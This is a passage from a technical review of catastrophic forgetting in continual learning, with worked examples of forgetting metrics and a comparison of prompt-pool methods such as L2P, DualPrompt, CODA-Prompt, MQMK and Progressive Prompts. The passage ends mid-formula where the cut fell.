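# Catastrophic forgetting and unseen tasks in prompt-based continual learning of language models

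## Forgetting, soft prompts and unseen tasks: the background

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. For example, a language model that has learned to summarise news and then trains on medical questions may answer those questions well but write worse summaries than before. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without this loss.

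Prompt-based continual learning is one approach to catastrophic forgetting in language models. It stores much of what the model learns from each task in a soft prompt, a short sequence of trainable vectors placed before the input. For each input, the system must choose among the stored prompts, often without a label for the input's task. Some inputs belong to unseen tasks, which never appeared in training, and no stored prompt fits them.

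The first researchers to measure forgetting in neural networks did not expect it to be so severe. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on a separate set. A little training on the second set erased most of what the networks had learned from the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less.

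Language models still suffer from catastrophic forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new one. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge fell.

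### Why training on task B overwrites task A

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the current data. Gradient descent does this by moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. When the current data come only from task B, the loss does not measure error on task A.

A model with two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is the squared difference between output and target. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Task B has one example, with input (1, 0) and target −1. Both weights start at 0, so the loss on A is 4. Training on A raises both weights equally until they reach 1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 0.

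Now train on B alone. B's output is just $w_1$, which stands at 1 and has to come down to −1. B's input multiplies $w_2$ by zero, so $w_2$ never moves. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the remaining distance:

| Steps on B | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss on B | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
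| many | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The loss on A ends at 4, the same as before any training, although the weights (−1, 3) solve both tasks perfectly. Training on B produces no gradient that would push $w_2$ up to 3. Alternating between the two tasks does, and the loss on A after each further round on B falls to 1, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, a 2022 paper on linear models fitted to one task after another, measures forgetting as the average squared loss over the tasks already seen, which is 2 at the bottom of the table. The paper calls forgetting "catastrophic" only when the worst case of this average does not shrink to zero however long the fitting continues.

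The same holds for real networks. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets task A under sequential training can learn both tasks when their examples alternate, so lack of capacity is not the cause. But Marek and colleagues found that capacity can matter. They pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (the word pieces a model reads), or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by losing English, even with a penalty for changing its old predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved without that loss. So a model has to forget something when its capacity is nearly used up, but a model with spare capacity forgets because its new training includes nothing from the old task.

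In language models, much of the forgetting seems to occur in the output embeddings, the vectors that score each possible next token. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different groups of parameters during training and traced the forgetting to these embeddings, specifically those of tokens that are rare in the new data. Raising one optimizer constant for the output embedding layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable.

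### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

Remedies for catastrophic forgetting fall into three families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, either real ones kept in a memory buffer or, as in LFPT5 and PCLL, ones the model generates. The second family adds a penalty to the loss that keeps weights near the values that worked for earlier tasks. The third gives each task its own parameters, such as soft prompts. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), rates replay as the most direct remedy but also the one that needs the most storage. Penalties need little storage. Separate parameters take little compute to train, but their number grows with the number of tasks and they slow the model slightly in use. Many systems combine families.

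The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

$$\text{loss on B} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big[\,F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after task A, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts, and $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ mattered to A. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of the loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter more. The stiffness has to vary, because when they gave every weight the same spring, the network retained task A better but could not learn task B properly.

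The two-weight model shows a weakness of the method. Task A depends on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so lowering one weight does no harm if the other rises by as much. The penalty has a separate term for each weight, so it penalizes both changes even when they cancel out. Both weights get the same $F$ of 2, and with $\lambda = 1$ the training on B stops at (0, 1), with a loss of 1 on each task, and doesn't reach the perfect solution (−1, 3). Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on large networks having many good solutions, some of them close to the old weights, and a two-weight model has few. Still, van de Ven and colleagues call the assumption of independent weights a known simplification, and some later methods relax it.

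Model size is a further obstacle, because a penalty of this kind needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, as *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay for large language models, notes. Gains from such penalties on language tasks have been modest. In *Domain Incremental Lifelong Learning in an Open World* (2023), which introduced the Diana system, Dai, Lang and colleagues trained a T5-base model on eight question-answering datasets in sequence. Sequential fine-tuning without any protection against forgetting ended at an average score of 46.81, compared with 47.81 for elastic weight consolidation and 51.30 for replay of 50 stored examples per task. Joint training on all eight datasets reached 59.23.

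### Soft prompts, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model first turns each token of a text into a vector, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and as many columns as the model's embedding width. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put $p$ extra rows $P$ in front of $X$ and ran the combined matrix $[P; X]$ through the model. In prompt tuning, the pre-trained model, called the backbone, stays frozen. The gradient passes back through it but changes only $P$. The rows of $P$ need not correspond to any words, and Lester and colleagues could interpret little in them apart from class labels they had used as starting values.

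A prompt of five rows of width 4,096 adds 20,480 parameters per task, whereas full fine-tuning of the largest T5 model requires a new copy of all 11 billion. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on the largest model but fell behind on smaller ones. Smaller models were also more sensitive to the prompt's length and starting values, while the largest did well with a single row. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, likewise reports that prompt tuning catches up with full fine-tuning at about 10 billion parameters. It also notes that prompt tuning adds computation because the model must process the extra rows with every input.

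LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, also freezes the original weights, but it changes what the layers compute. It adds a product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$. If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, this adds $r(n_{in} + n_{out})$ parameters, where $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are the layer's input and output sizes (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, that is 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. According to *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, it can cut the trainable parameters of GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and adds no delay when the model runs. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so keeping the old behaviour requires keeping a copy of the old weights.

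Training only a few parameters does not protect a model against forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. *A Deafening Silence* describes a 23-fold increase in forgetting when LoRA training also unfroze the output layer. An old task is protected if it has its own module and later training changes neither that module nor the backbone. Diana meets only half of this condition, because it trains its backbone along with its prompts.

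### Three test settings, and the task that fits none of them

A model with separate modules must choose which one to use, and how it can do so depends on the information it gets at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings. In task-incremental learning, each input comes with the name of its task. In domain-incremental learning, the name is missing, but the tasks pose the same kind of problem with the same possible answers, such as sorting film reviews, then restaurant reviews, into positive and negative. In class-incremental learning, the name is also missing, and each task adds new classes that the model must tell apart from all the old ones. For example, a model that learned to separate sport from politics, and later science from business, must choose among all four.

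The setting can matter more than the method. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias split the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each and ran the same methods under all three sets of rules. These are some of the final accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
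| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation appears to solve forgetting in the left-hand column but fails in the right-hand one, where 20% is about what a network scores if it recognises only the last two digits it learned. The penalty protects the old distinctions, but the network never trains on a 1 and a 2 together if they belong to different tasks. Replay lets it compare them by mixing examples from earlier tasks into training.

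Language tasks do not always fit into one setting. In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019) trained models on a stream of datasets without giving dataset names in training or testing. Their text classifier had to choose among 33 classes that arrived a few at a time, while their question-answering model had the same task throughout, marking the answer in a passage. Dai and colleagues use the term "domain-incremental" more loosely, applying it to their setting because the model is not told the task's name at test time, though their tasks range from classification to summarisation.

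All three settings assume that every test input comes from a task the model trained on. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, call this the closed-world assumption. In their formulation, a task predictor spreads a total probability of 1 over the tasks learned so far, so an input from an unseen task is still matched to one of them. Deciding separately for each task whether the input belongs to it avoids this, because the answer can be no for every task. Kim and colleagues proved that the two approaches are nearly equivalent for inputs from learned tasks, in that a good predictor yields good per-task detectors and vice versa. The equivalence does not cover inputs from unseen tasks, which *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) adds to the theory.

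### The score matrix and its four measures

To follow a model through a sequence of tasks, researchers test it on every task after each round of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after the model has learned task $i$. Dai and colleagues widened the matrix with columns for $N'$ unseen tasks next to the $N$ seen ones. An invented example with three seen tasks and one unseen:

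| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 70 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 76 | 80 | 22 | 38 |
| Task 3 | 58 | 66 | 74 | 35 |

Average performance is the mean of the bottom row over the seen tasks:

$$A_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{N,j} = \frac{58 + 66 + 74}{3} = 66$$

The average alone can mislead. A model that scores 0 on the first of two tasks and 100 on the second has the same average as one that scores 100 and then learns nothing, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out. Average forgetting separates the two. In the definition of Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, it is the mean drop from each earlier task's best past score to its final one:

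$$F_N = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\Big(\max_{i<N} R_{i,j} - R_{N,j}\Big) = \frac{(76-58)+(80-66)}{2} = 16$$

Backward transfer starts from the score right after the model learned the task, so that negative values mean forgetting:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\big(R_{N,j} - R_{j,j}\big) = \frac{(58-70)+(66-80)}{2} = -13$$

The two measures differ here because the score on task 1 rose from 70 to 76 while the model was learning task 2. Backward transfer does not capture that rise or the fall that cancelled it, which is why Chaudhry and colleagues preferred to use the best past score.

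Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on twenty tasks, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. On a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through each task's data and −0.40 with five. More training on each new task moved the weights further from the old solutions, as further steps on B did in the two-weight model.

The unseen-task score is the mean of the bottom row over the tasks that never entered training:

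$$A_{N'} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+N'} R_{N,j} = 35$$

When there is only one unseen task, unseen-task performance is the score on that task. Forgetting can't be measured on it, because the model never learned it. Joint training is the usual upper reference point for seen tasks, but it isn't an upper bound here, because the jointly trained model wasn't trained on task 4, the unseen task.

### The arithmetic of routing

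Routing means deciding, without being told the task, which stored prompt or module handles an input. Suppose a router picks the right prompt for a share $p$ of a task's inputs. The expected score is

$$E = p \times s_{\text{right}} + (1-p) \times s_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score with the task's own prompt and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ the score with another task's. Perfect routing would add $(1-p)(s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}})$, so the price of a bad router depends on how much worse the wrong prompts are. Diana identified the task correctly for 66.97% of test inputs. If the right prompt scored 60 and a wrong one 35 (both figures invented), the expected score would be 51.7, and routing errors would cost more than 8 points. With 55 for a wrong prompt they would cost less than 2. Tasks that resemble each other, or a system that keeps most of its knowledge in shared parameters,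 can get by with a mediocre router.

The three test settings are cases of the same formula. In task-incremental learning, $p$ is 1. In class-incremental learning, a wrong prompt leads to a class from the wrong task, so $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0 and the score is $p \times s_{\text{right}}$. Kim and colleagues derive the general version of this product, in which the probability of a class is the probability of its task times the probability of the class within that task. Domain-incremental learning lies in between, since a wrong prompt may still produce a right answer. The formula simplifies by treating routing errors as unrelated to difficulty, though inputs that are hard to route may well be hard to answer too.

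For an unseen task there is no $s_{\text{right}}$, because no prompt was ever trained on it. The expected score is then an average over wrong prompts, weighted by how often the router picks each. Suppose three stored prompts would score 30, 35 and 40 on the new task, and the router sends them 50%, 30% and 20% of its inputs. The expected score is 33.5, and better routing among these prompts cannot raise it above 40. A fallback prompt reserved for inputs that seem to come from no seen task can raise it further. Diana uses one whenever an input lies too far from every task's key vector. If the fallback scored 45 on the new task and caught 60% of its inputs, the expected score would rise to 40.4. The same test will send some inputs from seen tasks to the fallback by mistake. If it diverts a tenth of the inputs that would have reached their own prompt, and the fallback scores 50 on them where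 the right prompt scores 60, the average score on seen tasks falls by one point.

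## Learning to Prompt: a shared pool of prompts looked up by key

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents L2P, a method that gives each prompt in a pool a key vector. To route an input, L2P computes a query vector from it and uses the prompts whose keys are nearest the query. Diana's routing uses a version of the same lookup.

L2P and its two best-known successors, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt, classify images. All three use a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, much as a language model turns each token into a vector. Researchers adapted prompt tuning from language models to images, and later applied the prompt pool to language models.

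### How L2P handles one image

The backbone is a Vision Transformer already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. L2P never changes the backbone's weights. The pool holds $M$ prompts $P_1, \dots, P_M$. Each prompt $P_i$ consists of a few vectors of width 768 and has a key $k_i$, a single vector of the same width.

An image $x$ first goes through the backbone without any prompt. The network has an extra position, the class token, whose output vector summarizes the whole image, and L2P uses this vector as the query $q(x)$. Since the backbone stays frozen, an image's query is the same after ten tasks as after one.

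L2P then computes the cosine distance between the query and every key:

$$\gamma(q, k) = 1 - \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. L2P selects the $N$ keys with the smallest distances, puts their prompts in front of the image's patch vectors and runs the backbone a second time on the longer sequence. It then averages the output vectors at the prompt positions and passes the average to a classifier, a trained layer that gives each class a score.

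Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss on the answer} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{chosen } i} \gamma\big(q(x), k_i\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The classification loss trains the chosen prompts and the classifier, while the sum of distances pulls the chosen keys towards the query. The classification loss doesn't train the keys, because choosing the $N$ smallest distances is a discrete step and no gradient passes back through it. Each key therefore moves towards the inputs that select it, whether or not its prompt helps classify them.

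The prompt pool is small. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues used ten prompts of five vectors each and chose five prompts per image. Each prompt and its key have 5 × 768 + 768 = 4,608 numbers, so the pool has 46,080, equal to 0.05% of the backbone's parameter count.

If task boundaries are known during training, L2P can optionally penalize prompts that earlier tasks chose often. It multiplies each prompt's distance by that prompt's share of earlier tasks' choices, $h_i$. This makes heavily used prompts rank as further away, while a prompt that no earlier task used gets a product of 0 and ranks first. L2P applies this penalty only in training and uses the plain distances at test time.

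### Two lookups by hand

In this example, the pool has three prompts with two-dimensional keys, and the lookup chooses the two nearest. All the vectors below have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product. For query A and key 1, the cosine is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| | Key 1: (1, 0) | Key 2: (0, 1) | Key 3: (−0.6, 0.8) | Prompts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
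| Query A: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 and 2 |
| Query A in training, with shares 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 3 and 1 |
| Query B: (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 3 and 1 |

Query A is close to keys 1 and 2, so the lookup picks their prompts. With the penalty on frequently used prompts, it picks the rarely used prompt 3 instead of prompt 2.

Query B is at more than a right angle to all three keys. Its nearest key, at a distance of 1.28, is farther away than even the farthest key was from query A. The lookup still ranks the keys and returns prompts 3 and 1. L2P compares the distances only with one another, so it cannot answer "none of these", however far away the keys are. This is known as the closed-world assumption.

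The same thing can happen in training, with more lasting effects. Suppose query B comes from a new task. The loss pulls keys 3 and 1 towards query B, and training on the new task then changes prompt 1, which query A's task was using.

### What L2P scored, and which part earned it

Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten class-incremental tasks of ten classes each. L2P ended with an average performance of 83.83 and average forgetting of 7.63. Sequential fine-tuning of the same backbone scored 33.61, elastic weight consolidation 47.01 and joint training 90.85. The best of five replay methods reached 83.94, but it needed a memory buffer of 5,000 images.

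They also tried 5-datasets, a sequence of five quite different collections that includes everyday objects, clothing, house numbers and letters. L2P scored 81.14 there, and they removed its parts one at a time:

| Version of L2P on 5-datasets | Average performance | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt for all five tasks | 51.96 | 26.60 |
| No trained keys (the mean of each prompt serves as its key) | 58.33 | 20.45 |
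| No penalty on often-used prompts | 62.26 | 17.84 |
| Complete | 81.14 | 4.64 |

On 5-datasets, the pool without the penalty beat a single prompt by about 10 points, and the penalty added another 19. The pool held 20 prompts and each image used four, so each of the five tasks could have four of its own. Most of the gain therefore came from steering the tasks onto different prompts during training, with the help of known task boundaries. On CIFAR-100, L2P ran without the penalty, and the tasks largely shared all ten prompts.

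L2P's closest test of unseen inputs used CORe50, a set of pictures of 50 objects in eleven settings. The model trained on eight settings, one after another, and was tested on the other three. L2P scored 78.33, against 82.15 for joint training. However, all the test objects had appeared in training, so the correct answer was always a trained class.

### DualPrompt: one shared prompt, and one per task

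*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of prompt. All tasks share one G-Prompt (for "general"), and each task also has its own E-Prompt (for "expert") with a single key. During training, the model is told which task it is on and uses that task's E-Prompt, so a new task can't change an old task's E-Prompt or key. At test time the model isn't told the task, so it uses the E-Prompt with the nearest key, as in L2P. The G-Prompt still changes with each new task.

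DualPrompt also changes where the vectors go, adding them inside the attention layers, where each position gathers information from the others. The shared prompt goes in layers 1 and 2 and the task's own prompt in layers 3 to 5, which were chosen through a search on validation images.

DualPrompt scored 86.51 on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, against L2P's 83.86. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 classes of object as cartoons, graffiti, origami and so on, DualPrompt scored 68.13 and L2P 61.57, while joint training scored 79.13. DualPrompt's split into shared and separate prompts may not explain its lead. In *CODA-Prompt*, Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) rebuilt both methods in one code base and let L2P put its prompts in the same five layers as DualPrompt. L2P then scored 71.66 on ImageNet-R, and DualPrompt 71.32.

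Another experiment in the DualPrompt paper supports the same conclusion. With only the shared prompt, used in a single layer and without lookup, the system scored 63.41 on ImageNet-R. It scored 65.10 with only the task-specific prompts and 66.77 with both. One prompt, given to every image, therefore held a sizeable part of what the system had learned.

### CODA-Prompt: a blend instead of a choice

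Smith and colleagues objected to the way the keys learn. In L2P and DualPrompt a key moves towards its inputs and gets no signal about whether its prompt led to right answers. They replaced the choice with a weighted sum of $M$ prompt components:

$$p = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m P_m, \qquad \alpha_m = \cos\big(q(x) \odot A_m,\; K_m\big)$$

Here $K_m$ is the key of component $m$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $A_m$ is a trained vector that scales each entry of the query before it is compared with the key, so the weight of a component for animal faces need not depend on features that matter only for cars. Because the weighted sum is differentiable, the gradient of the answer loss reaches the components, the keys and the vectors $A_m$.

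Because the sum is smooth, every task could also alter every component. CODA-Prompt therefore freezes the old components and adds new ones when a new task begins. A penalty keeps components, keys and the vectors $A_m$ nearly orthogonal to one another, so that the new ones interfere less with the old. Without this penalty, the score on ImageNet-R fell from 75.45 to 70.66, slightly below DualPrompt's 71.32. Joint training reached 77.13.

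Blending does not solve the problem of query B. If the vectors $A_m$ leave the query unchanged, query A gets the prompt $0.8P_1 + 0.6P_2$, and query B gets $-0.6P_1 - 0.8P_2 - 0.28P_3$. All of query B's weights are negative, and there is no reason to expect the resulting prompt to help. Only a query orthogonal to every key would get a prompt of zeros, which is the closest CODA-Prompt comes to using no prompt.

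### Replacing the lookup with chance

If the lookup finds the right prompt, a random choice among the same prompts should do clearly worse. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) ran that comparison on CIFAR-100 in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* The model sees each image once, some classes appear in more than one task, and the model is not told when the task changes. Every version had a shared prompt in each of the first two attention layers. In the next three layers, they varied the number of prompts and the method of choosing among them, and they ran each version with five random seeds.

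| Prompts per layer | How the system chooses | Trained parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearest key | 560,000 | 82.12 ± 1.66 |
| 10 | At random | 553,000 | 81.85 ± 1.78 |
| 1 | No choice | 138,000 | 82.38 ± 1.95 |

The three scores differ by at most about half a point, and each varies by nearly two points across seeds, so they don't show that one prompt beats ten. They do show that the trained lookup had no measurable benefit over chance, even though its keys were extra parameters to train.

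Park and colleagues then looked at which prompts the existing systems picked. L2P's choices had no visible connection to the image's class. MISA, a stronger recent method, separated the classes a little better but left some prompts almost unused. The correct choice for DualPrompt is the prompt for the image's own task, which it picked less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues had measured this in an appendix to the DualPrompt paper. The lookup found the right task's prompt for 55.8% of ImageNet-R images, and supplying the right prompt every time raised the score only from 68.13 to 71.97. By the routing formula, a wrong prompt therefore scores about 63, or 9 points less than the right one. Wang and colleagues explained that mistakes lower the score so little because the shared prompt still helps and the wrong prompt tends to come from a similar task.

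Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, found that the prompts hardly differ from one image to the next after training. They measured the cosine similarity between each test image's prompt and the average prompt, on a scale where 100 means that every image gets the same one. The similarity was below 30 before training. After training on CIFAR-100, it was 96.93 for L2P and 99.75 for CODA-Prompt. L2P's accuracy fell only from 85.02% to 84.71% when they deleted 30% of its prompts at random, and rose to 86.47% when they instead removed the lookup altogether.

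Thede and colleagues also tried to improve the lookup by computing the queries with a copy of the backbone fine-tuned on all the tasks at once, which would not be available in real continual learning. The prompts became somewhat more distinct, but most scores fell, with CODA-Prompt's dropping from 86.17 to 79.79. They attribute this to more specialised prompts overfitting the latest task and losing more of the earlier ones. Across nine image benchmarks, a single prompt with 770 trained parameters averaged 69.4, against 65.8 for L2P and 66.3 for CODA-Prompt.

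The classifier matters far more than the lookup. In class-incremental training, the current images contain none of the old classes, so ordinary training pushes the old classes' scores down. L2P and DualPrompt avoid this by leaving those scores alone while training on a new task. When Smith and colleagues gave plain sequential fine-tuning the same protection, without any prompts, its ImageNet-R result rose from 10.12 to 48.93. Thede and colleagues trained a protected classifier on the frozen backbone, also without prompts, and reached 83.1 on CIFAR-100, two points below L2P. SinglePrompt, which Park and colleagues built later, keeps one prompt per layer and is designed mainly to improve the classifier. It reached 87.53 on CIFAR-100, but only 51.81 when they stopped masking classes absent from the current batch.

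Much of the success of prompt pools on these benchmarks therefore came from a good frozen backbone with a carefully trained classifier on top. The one exception in this evidence is 5-datasets, where a single prompt lost 29 points. Neither Park and colleagues nor Thede and colleagues tested on it.

### Better matching

Tu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* that the lookup fails because it is crude, and that a better one, such as their method MQMK, would improve results. The backbone computes an ordinary query without any prompt, so the query contains nothing learned from the tasks. A single key also has to represent a whole task, which on these benchmarks is a small random set of unrelated classes.

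MQMK changes both the query and the keys. It runs the image through the backbone once with each task's prompt, which produces one query per task, and it gives each task one key per class. It then compares each task's query only with that task's keys and picks the task with the best match overall.

On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, the share of images that got their own task's prompt rose from 45.15% to 77.97%, and accuracy rose by 8.21 points. The full gain required both more keys and more queries. Adding only keys raised accuracy by 2.84 points, and adding only queries lowered it by 8.13. In the main comparison, MQMK scored 78.36, less than a point below joint training.

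MQMK has to run the backbone once for every task. With ten tasks, it took 72.62 milliseconds per image with the runs in sequence, compared with 14.65 for the ordinary lookup. Running them in parallel cut this to 7.48, given enough hardware. A variant that needs less compute averages all the task prompts into one and queries once with it. It matched 75.40% of the ImageNet-R images correctly and, on CIFAR-100, did better than the full method.

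Tu and colleagues also measured the effect of using the wrong prompt. Images that the ordinary lookup had misrouted scored 62.06, and the same images scored 88.68 with the right prompt, a gap of nearly 27 points. The DualPrompt figures implied a gap of 9. Part of the larger gap is an artefact, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, because the right prompt reveals the task. It makes images of one task look alike to the classifier, which narrows the possible classes to that task's own. Images that the lookup had routed correctly scored only 79.33, so the misrouted images were, if anything, easier to classify once they had the right prompt.

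The apparent contradiction with Thede and colleagues, who improved the query and lost accuracy, arises because the two experiments started from different prompts. L2P's prompts had grown so alike that choosing between them made little difference, and sharpening the query mainly changed how they trained. MQMK gives each task its own long prompt and uses the task's identity to select that prompt during training. Tu and colleagues found that longer and deeper prompts improved MQMK but made the ordinary lookup worse. Accurate lookup therefore helps when prompts are specialised, and without it specialised prompts can reduce accuracy.

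### Making a wrong prompt less harmful

The other approach accepts that the lookup will often be wrong. Gao, Cen and Chang (2024), in *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, noticed that existing methods train each task's classifier only with that task's own prompt, but at test time the classifier also receives images paired with other prompts. Their system, CPrompt, draws a prompt at random at each training step from all those learned so far, with the older ones frozen, and trains the current classifier to give the right answer with that prompt. By the tenth task, the new prompt would be drawn in only a tenth of the steps, so CPrompt also trains it at every step using a second, temporary classifier.

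Gao and colleagues tested this on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car, which they split into ten tasks. They forced the model to use the first task's prompt on all the later tasks, where it scored 48.83 without the new training and 59.75 with it. In ordinary use, the complete CPrompt system, which also adjusts the classifiers of old tasks, scored 66.77, and CODA-Prompt scored 62.24.

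CPrompt also has one key per class, and its results show that better matching can add little accuracy. On a plain version of the system, the extra keys raised the share of correct prompt choices from 19.44% to 39.83%, but accuracy only from 61.96% to 63.66%. Accuracy was 67.50% when the system was told the correct task. Under the routing formula, the scores of 61.96% and 67.50% imply an accuracy of about 60.6% with a wrong prompt, 7 points below the accuracy with the right one. With 39.83% correct choices, the formula then predicts 63.4%, within a third of a point of the 63.66% that Gao and colleagues measured.

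### From image classes to text tasks

These methods adapt to text fairly easily, since any frozen text encoder can supply the query and prompts were first used with language models. Dai and colleagues ran L2P and DualPrompt on text as baselines for Diana, and SAPT, a later system for language models, takes a weighted combination of its modules, much as CODA-Prompt does. It is less clear whether the findings about the lookup also hold for text.

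Most of the image benchmarks split one dataset into random groups of classes. Nothing in a photograph of a bicycle shows that "bicycle" belongs to task 4, so it isn't surprising that task 4's prompt is hard to find with a query, or that another task's prompt works nearly as well. Text tasks often differ in more obvious ways. A request to summarise an article looks nothing like a multiple-choice question, and a prompt trained for one could badly hurt performance on the other. That would make routing both easier and more important, as on 5-datasets, where separate prompts mattered most. But some text sequences consist of several similar question-answering datasets, and these may behave more like CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues ran their random-choice test only on images, and a language system that reports gains from its lookup needs the same test to show that the lookup caused them.

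The remedies that worked best on images are also the hardest to transfer to language models. A language model that writes its answers has no separate block of class scores for each task. It scores the same vocabulary of tokens for every task, and a task's "classes" are words that other tasks use too. The problem still exists in text, where *A Deafening Silence* traced forgetting to the output embeddings. SinglePrompt's masking would need a new design to help there, and Park and colleagues tested it only on image classes.

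None of these studies tested the kind of unseen task that matters for language models, one the model never trained on but may still be able to do. An image classifier has no output for a class it never trained on, so it fails on such an image whichever prompt it gets. A language model can often answer a new kind of question from what its backbone has already learned, and the prompt it receives may help or interfere. MQMK improves the matching but still assigns every input, including one from an unseen task, to the stored task with the highest score. A single shared prompt at least treats an unfamiliar input like any other. CPrompt's training comes closest, because it includes wrong prompts and every stored prompt is wrong for an unseen task. But it needs labelled examples of the task, and an unseen task has none.

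## Progressive Prompts and LAPS: one prompt for each named task

Routing errors can't occur when every input is labeled with its task. Progressive Prompts (2023) and LAPS (2026) both work in this task-incremental setting and learn one soft prompt per task. Progressive Prompts keeps the backbone frozen, which prevents forgetting but limits what it can learn to what fits in a few trained vectors. LAPS also trains the backbone, so the old prompts no longer match it and LAPS has to repair them.

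### How Progressive Prompts works

*Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) builds on an older design called progressive networks, which adds a new copy of the whole network for every task. This is impractical for a language model with billions of weights, so *Progressive Prompts* adds only a soft prompt for each task.

Suppose the tasks are film reviews, then news topics, then pairs of questions that may mean the same thing. For the film reviews, the system trains a prompt $P_1$, and the backbone reads $[P_1, x]$, where $x$ is the input text. When the news task begins, $P_1$ freezes. The system puts a new prompt in front of it, the backbone reads $[P_2, P_1, x]$, and the gradient changes only $P_2$. The question pairs get $[P_3, P_2, P_1, x]$. For task $k$, training minimises

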